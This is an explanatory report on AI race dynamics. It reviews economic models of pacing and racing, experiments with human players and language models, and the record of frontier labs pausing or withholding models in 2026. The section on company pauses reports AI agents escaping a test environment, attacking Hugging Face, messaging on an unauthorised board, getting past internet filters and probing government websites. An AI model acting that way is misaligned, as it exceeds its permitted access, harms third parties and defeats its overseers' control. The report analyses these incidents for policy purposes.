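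Suppose, for illustration, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and cuts its rival's by 10 per cent, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year. Pacing together is worth 4.0 years of current profit to each firm, and Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

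| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together, in years of profit | Equilibrium | Longest wait for safety that tied firms accept | Longest concealment that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2 | Racing | None | None |
| 6% | 3.8 | Either | 4 months | 10 months |
| 9% | 3.4 | Either | 15 months | 6 years |
| 12% | 3.1 | Pacing | 22 months | Any |

At 9 per cent, both firms would rather pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In a similar example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader slows down until a rival that never stops racing catches up. The leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

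The fourth column shows why two level firms may pause when they are a little above the threshold but race when they are far above it. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up, and the firms' profits don't grow. A safe future is worth a short wait to them, but not a long one. In this example, every year of racing past the threshold takes a year of waiting to undo, so two firms facing a 9 per cent hazard would pause after one year of racing past it, but not after two. Developers that could have slowed down together may therefore lose the chance if they race for too long.

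Firms have more reason to pace if they are patient, because the worst of the danger usually comes later in a race. They also have more reason to pace if safety research is faster, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety comes to full speed.

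### Finding out in time

Two firms can sustain a slowdown by each threatening to race forever once it sees the other speed up. The threat is weaker if cheating stays hidden. A developer usually has a model working internally before releasing it, so rivals can tell from its products only how capable its models were some time ago.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, it leads by (1 − *g*) times the lag, and it keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed. When the hazard is 6 per cent, pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than ten months, but at 9 per cent it holds with a lag of up to six years (last column of the table). Racing also remains possible at any hazard under the looser definition of equilibrium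 they use here, because a firm that slows down alone removes none of the danger while its rival races.

They suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside companies and track unreleased models. Knowing rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, but it helps here, since a firm can respond to what it sees. However, the assumption that an unreleased model creates no risk is doubtful, because a developer could lose control of a model it never released.

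*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another paper by the same economists, models firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. It recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, stopping is permanent and only pushing the technology further creates danger, so the danger ends when the last firm stops.

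If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the hazard becomes so high that a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, as the only firm still advancing, stop too, so neither goes any further. Competing firms can still take the technology further than a monopolist would.

The result changes if firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If time in the paper's worked example is measured in years, firms discount future profit at 10 per cent a year and a race would end in catastrophe after one year on average. If both firms stop at once, each gets the equivalent of ten years of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7. Racing until catastrophe is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than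 15 years on average to arrive. For a less dangerous technology, where catastrophe would take 20 months on average, the same formula gives a threshold of seven years.

Others would almost certainly notice if a frontier developer shut down its research for that long. But in the model, news of a shutdown proves that the research has stopped, and in reality it seldom would, because the developer might have moved the work elsewhere.

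Faster news creates a different problem, because each firm would rather stop second. The second to stop gets slightly ahead and avoids the risk that its rival won't follow. Both therefore carry on for a while, each hoping the other will stop first, and the danger grows as they wait. Economists call this a war of attrition. The advantage of stopping second lasts only as long as the delay in the news, so when news is fast enough, the most they can overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

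### A rival that might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each might be facing a "crazy" rival that never stops. If the firms' trust that their rivals are rational is low enough, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe, even when both firms are rational. With more trust, stopping immediately and racing until catastrophe are both equilibria. With still more trust, stopping first is worth the risk, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

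Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is in the middle of this range. Suppose, in the worked example, that each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Cooperation is still possible, because racing is so destructive. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because it would be too dangerous to keep racing while they waited for the news. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting becomes the better plan, so both firms wait and neither stops. If it takes less than about 7 months, a rational firm does better to stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

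These figures come from one set of made-up parameters, so they don't indicate how fast real monitoring has to be. They do show that monitoring can be good enough to give each side a reason to wait for the other to go first, but too slow to make going first worthwhile.

The hopeful results in *Racing to Ruin* also depend on the risk ending when development stops. If existing models stayed dangerous, a firm would weigh its gains against how fast the risk was growing rather than how high it already was. A severe but steady risk would then give firms no reason to stop racing, and firms that already expected disaster would have little to lose by continuing.

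### The prize and the shared danger

Developers might hurry because they want to beat each other, or because much of the harm from hurrying falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes with a model of three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

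Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Safety knowledge also builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous, so delay is useful. At full speed, half of the progress and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months of the takeoff.

A lab accepts another month of delay if it reduces the hazard enough. For *N* labs racing each other, the required reduction is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

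If the three labs decided together, they would need each month of delay to reduce the hazard by only *r*, or 0.25 per cent, because one of them gets the prize in any case. Acting separately, each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. Competing for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing lab refuses any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 per cent.

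| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
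| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table maximises the labs' joint profits and leaves out customers and anyone else a catastrophe would harm. Even so, the labs would nearly stop capability research, and the takeoff would last almost six years. A modest cut achieves little because compute keeps growing. Halving research's share of compute from 50 to 25 per cent would lengthen the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

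Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule achieves. But the contest's share of the reduction depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is about 65 per cent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger to win the same prize.

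Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of labs and an estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 per cent. All of these are the group's judgements, not measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The contest looks powerful partly because it accounts for whatever speed the other forces don't explain. The model's own estimate is that a common rule would lead to 69 months and 6 per cent, if those inputs are right.

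The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle on spending half their compute on research. If the contest keeps its original strength and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, labs spend the maximum of 95 per cent on research.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and harm to others that labs don't count would then push them past 50 per cent even without a contest. Typical survey medians are below this threshold, though they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Gan's lower-risk case uses 25 per cent. In that case, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average.

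The result also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If Gan removes that learning from the model, delay only increases exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

### More labs, or one careful lab

When another lab joins the race, each existing lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. In Gan's figures, when there are two labs, each will delay for a month only if that reduces the hazard by at least 5.0 per cent. This threshold rises to 8.3 per cent with three labs and 10.6 per cent with four. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less research as competition increases, but the total risk still rises with each additional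 lab, from one to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the same reasoning as in the one-shot example where only the winner's system can fail.

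Limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI but does not always reduce the danger. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI less dangerous because firms have more to spend on safety. A government that wanted fewer, richer developers would have to accept more concentrated power, and critics already warn that regulation could mainly protect today's leading companies.

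The models differ on how much one careful lab can do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond much less. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. With a smaller prize, the others could even speed up in response to a small cut.

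In Gan's model, each lab picks one level of research for the whole takeoff, so a careful lab can't offer to stay slow only while its rivals do. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make such an offer. When the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, both may then pace, so one firm's restraint can lead to lasting safety. But this works only if the rival intends to pace once it has caught up.

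Requiring more safety work is also a poor substitute for limiting speed. If every lab in Gan's model had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise their research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce that chance to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not slow the race.

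### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

No lab could then get ahead, so more research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. The labs would also share a single frontier. If one of three labs did a little more research, powerful AI would arrive sooner for all of them, but the time saved and the danger added would each be a third of what they would be if all three labs did the same. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against delay in the same proportions as the whole industry.

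This requires labs to publish all their findings immediately. A lab that published late would have a head start until it did, and some of the competition would return. A lab could also keep its best work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, would read the findings too, and people outside the labs might use them to do harm. An outside evaluator avoids some of these problems by reporting how capable an AI model is without explaining how to build it.

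### What the results depend on

In all of these models, companies that care only about their own profits can do better by slowing down together, provided the danger is large enough. Restraint generally becomes easier as the technology becomes more dangerous. Competition by itself does not make racing the only outcome. Racing is the only outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is low, and in *Racing to Ruin* when trust is low. Someone who thinks developers are bound to race therefore has to argue that they see little danger, distrust each other too much, or can't detect cheating in time.

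Rivals that slow down may still build powerful AI eventually. Firms that keep pace with a rising safety threshold eventually reach every level of capability, and Gan's labs finish their takeoff after 69 months. *Racing to Ruin* is the only model in which anyone stops for good. The models are therefore mainly useful for judging whether competition will lead to powerful AI *soon* or *without adequate safety*, and provide little evidence about whether anyone will *ever* build it.

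Cooperation in these models depends heavily on the small number of players. With two firms, each knows whom to watch and whom to punish. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about the case where firms instantly see a rival stop extends to more firms, but with many rivals and slow news about what they are doing, a firm would have to trust all of them at once. None of the models allows for a new company entering while the others are holding back.

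The firms also all know the hazard, so they can't disagree about it as the worried and confident governments do in the one-shot example. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also know where the safety threshold is. Real developers, however, disagree about which models are safe, and might not learn that they had crossed the threshold until something went wrong.

Finally, the players are companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government can subsidise its developers, restrain them by law or attack a rival's data centres, and it may want military power more than profit. Some researchers model states directly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), study when two states will cut corners to deploy a technology that endangers both. Tan, in *The Suicide Region* (2025), asks why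 the United States and China are both speeding up when, according to the standard theory of investment, great uncertainty is a reason to wait.

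## Do people behave as the race models predict?

The race models assume that developers choose whatever serves them best. Real people may hate losing more than the models assume, or give less weight to the odds. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on companies building powerful AI, so the evidence comes from games played for small sums, scientists competing in another field, and role-playing exercises.

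### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired the players and told each to act as a company racing the other for technological supremacy. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

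Unsafe moves also earned players more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But players who had been unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned, though only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a cap of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

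The rules imply the following average earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe:

| Player's plan | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move, then safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe move is enough to beat such a rival, and it adds little risk even with the highest cap. Players are therefore always tempted to make one, but with the two higher caps, making only unsafe moves is worse than making none.

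After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64.0 per cent of the time with the 10 per cent cap, 55.8 per cent with the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent with the 90 per cent cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful with the 90 per cent cap than with the 60 per cent cap, but they were not. With the 90 per cent cap, a winner who was unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. Two players who stayed safe throughout would have collected about 59 units each.

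Players were somewhat less careful with the 10 per cent cap, but this is weak evidence that they responded to the danger. The researchers added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

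Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, and it predicts a much sharper response to the cap than real players showed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main version predicts unsafe moves 99 per cent of the time with the lowest cap, 98 per cent with the middle one and 2 per cent with the highest. The model fits real players better if its imaginary players hardly respond to earnings and often try strategies at random. The fit improves largely because this drops the assumption that people follow the incentives closely.

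This is evidence against the more optimistic race models, in which developers slow down because they see that the danger has grown. The players saw their own risk on the screen in every round, and many kept going. But they had only a few pounds at stake, and a company's directors would presumably think for longer about a danger to their lives.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found nothing in their planned tests, so they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time was unsafe about 70 per cent of the time if a rival had just made an unsafe move. The effect was weaker in the statistical model they had planned to use, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, the effect just missed significance for players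 whose own last move had been safe. A gambling task before the race, meant to measure each player's taste for risk, did not predict who would be unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time was unsafe about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind and 43 per cent when one step ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored players' first moves. But players who had just been unsafe tended to take more risks the further ahead they were. Pham and colleagues also report that winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers, but that is partly because unsafe moves put players ahead. To separate cause from effect, experimenters would have to give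 randomly chosen players a head start.

The game's rules give laggards a reason to be reckless. A player who loses can't suffer a setback, so a player who has given up on winning earns more by being unsafe in every remaining round. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a loser's carelessness does no harm. A lagging AI company that lost control of its system might not be protected in this way. But the effect is plausible, because earlier experiments with contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, often found that people took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

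The risk in this game is also private, because a setback hurts only the player who has it. A catastrophe in AI would ruin careful developers along with careless ones. The experiment therefore probably understates how unsafely selfish people would act in a real AI race. A player can avoid the risk completely by being careful, but a careful AI developer would still be exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it would gain less from caution. People who care about others might instead hold back more when their recklessness could hurt everyone. The experiment had no version with shared risk, so we can't tell from it which effect is larger.

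The experiment also had no version without a rival. Every player competed under the same rules, so it can show how people behave during a race, but not how much less careful the race made them.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported testing seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the same game. Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared the results with those of 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22 and 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

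The models' play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven patterns, Claude Opus 5's included only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every choice with the lowest cap and in almost none with the highest. At those two caps, it came closer than people did to what the theory predicts.

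Part of this contrast comes from the design, because sixty records of one model playing itself are bound to look more alike than the records of 340 people playing strangers. One person who played sixty times might also look fairly uniform.

A model's behaviour also depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from least to most willing to take risks. Switching from the first description to the last raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results therefore don't show that one company's models are naturally cautious and another's reckless.

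Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Several of the theoretical models predict that races with more players are more dangerous, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

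It isn't clear how well the models could keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It stated the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but was right only 22 per cent of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17 per cent when calculating an expected payoff. A model like that can produce a sensible-looking series of moves without keeping track of who is winning. These results matter mainly if companies let AI systems advise on strategy or choose it, and they are a poor guide to what the people running those companies will do.

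### Scientists racing to solve proteins

Better evidence that competition reduces care comes from professionals whose careers were at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public database, which scores each one on measures of quality such as how much detail the X-rays revealed and how well the finished model fits the measurements. Researchers can't easily raise these scores by presenting their work more persuasively.

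Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. For each, they used facts known before the work began, such as the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

The promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to have a second team close to finishing too. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to complete a project after collecting the X-ray data, but they completed the promising proteins about two and a half months faster. Those results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins doesn't fully explain it.

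The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but size is not the only source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and cared less about being first. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, and their work on promising proteins was also lower in quality, but by much less. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made the work on promising proteins more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse.

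This comparison assumes that promising proteins were equally difficult for both kinds of group. If the mapping groups cared somewhat about being first, the comparison would understate the effect of competition. In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked scientists from several fields about projects and randomly varied how competitive the projects appeared. The scientists expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed competition was fierce. These answers show only what scientists say they would do, but they agree with the records of what biologists did.

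Structural biologists seem to have feared losing races more than the facts justified. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that projects that finished second were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools, an association of university information schools. But the 877 structural biologists in a survey overestimated both the harm of finishing second and the chance of it, which they put at 27 per cent. In the data for *Race to the Bottom*, only about 8 per cent of the new structures from ordinary laboratories had a rival team close behind. That count excludes rivals who gave up early, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. AI developers, who often can't see each other's unreleased models, could easily make the same mistake and cut corners to beat rivals who are further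 behind than they think.

A poor protein structure is also much easier to correct than a catastrophe. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. With powerful AI, there might be no later team to correct the first one's mistakes. Developers who understood this might be more careful than the biologists. But the biologists were least careful when competing for the largest prizes, and AI developers are competing for a far larger one.

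### When players can negotiate

The laboratory players could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or leave the race. Strategy exercises give players more of these options. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, people act as the leaders of governments and technology companies while AI advances over several imagined years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the imagined world less stable. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Weak computer security and unexpected crises also changed the course of games.

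These games provide much weaker evidence than a count of protein structures. The evidence consists of observations by facilitators who helped run the games, and there was no comparison group. The designers decided how quickly AI would advance and what dangers it would bring, so the games can't test those assumptions. Players also had no shareholders or voters to answer to, which makes it easier both to sign a treaty and to break one. The games are more useful for finding ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

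The protein study gives good reason to expect that AI companies competing for a large prize will cut corners. The laboratory race is weaker evidence that those falling behind will cut more. Neither shows that competitors can't stop, because even the safe move took the laboratory players forward, and none of the biologists had a reason to want an important protein left unsolved. But the mapping groups, which used the same methods as the other biologists on the same kind of problem, did not hurry the most important work, because their funders had given them a different goal.

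## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

The groups that mapped proteins for public funders could be patient because nobody was paying them to be first. OpenAI's founders hoped for similar freedom in 2015, when they set it up as a nonprofit that didn't need to earn a return. Investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and it competes with several other frontier developers for customers, chips and staff.

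### The case for joining in

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, when Musk sued the company.

Others later applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left it and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that they thought the overall risk from AI could be lower with a careful company than without one. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. That July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could,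 but that this didn't seem realistic.

Each founder may have been right that his company would be more careful than the others, but each new company gave the others another rival to worry about. Altman had wanted OpenAI partly so that Google wouldn't be first, but OpenAI made Google go faster. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot of their own.

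A careful company that joins the race improves the chance of a good outcome only if the added competition doesn't make the other developers and itself too much less safe. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that someone at Anthropic might see an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Suppose Anthropic joins two other developers and all three are equally likely to finish first. The average chance of a good outcome rises from 60 to about 67 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and that lowers each developer's chance by more than about 7 points, joining makes things worse. If four developers were already racing, a drop of more than 4 points would be enough.

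Amodei answers that a careful company also changes how the others behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this raised the two rivals' chances from 60 to 65 per cent, the average in the example would be 70. He concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds the field up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could have much of this influence from second place, as Amodei himself says in a footnote. Mowshowitz also thinks the standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate, in which case raising rivals to it isn't worth the extra speed.

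There is some evidence that competition can both spread safety promises and weaken them. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do it too. But over the preceding years, the companies had been making their safety promises easier to escape.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

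Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a pledge to pause training if the company's safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This greatly narrows the circumstances in which it would pause, since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

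Such clauses have a reasonable defence. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, one company's restraint may protect nobody, and a promise that its managers would certainly break does little good. But the clauses let a company lower its standards when a rival is careless without obliging it to raise them when a rival is careful. One reckless developer could therefore set off a general decline in safety standards, as each company cited the last one to relax.

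Companies have also rushed their testing. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be true, but one of the GPT-4 testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months. These developers seem to have saved time on checks, as the structural biologists did when competing for important proteins.

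### What the companies paused

The record of 2026 is more encouraging. The table lists the main times OpenAI and Anthropic gave up speed or sales for safety. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success.

| Measure in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
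| Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations (April) | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No date set for general release | Sales to everyone else | Anyone could see that it wasn't on general sale |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Its agents' attack on another company | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Delay to new models | Mainly OpenAI |
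| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Agents that got around its controls | Until it has more safeguards | Unknown, but it grows with time | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model's failure to stay reliably within its permitted scope in internal tests | No new date | Sales of a finished or nearly finished model | Anyone could see the missing release, but not the tests |
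| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model (November) | A higher standard that it set itself | At least six weeks, to January | Six weeks in a close race | Anthropic, and evaluators to the extent it lets them |
| Anthropic waits before using new models to improve their successors (November) | The same concern about speed | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Two weeks of a better research assistant | The same |

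The attack that led to the August pause happened in July 2026. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Holland & Knight call it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

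OpenAI paused some of its training, then restarted its largest run and, six days later, on 3 September, began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month it found that an agent in training had got past its internet filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, and the Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, an OpenAI spokesman said the company wouldn't resume training its most capable models until it had added safeguards.

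These measures restrict different things. Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, protects the public from misuse and gives up revenue, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. A pause in training delays the next model directly. The 14-day wait is the only measure in the table aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If Anthropic produced four such models a year, the waits would add up to eight weeks, though it would still be using its older models to help build new ones during that time.

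Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have paused training in the same way. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. xAI, now part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 two days later, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google released a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September. It announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, a few days after news of OpenAI's second pause, but at first limited who could use it.

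Two leading companies slowed some of their work, and at least three others kept releasing models. Those releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pauses, since the companies must have begun the work months earlier. Any such speedup would show up later, in the size and timing of the training runs they started during the autumn.

### Asking for everyone to slow down

Many people at these companies say AI development is moving faster than they would like. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". By a later count, it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists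 of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

This sounds like a coordination game, but the signatories asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. None of them promised to stop work, and they gave up little by signing. The statement is good evidence that leaders of several companies are concerned, but weaker evidence that those companies would accept a real limit if offered one.

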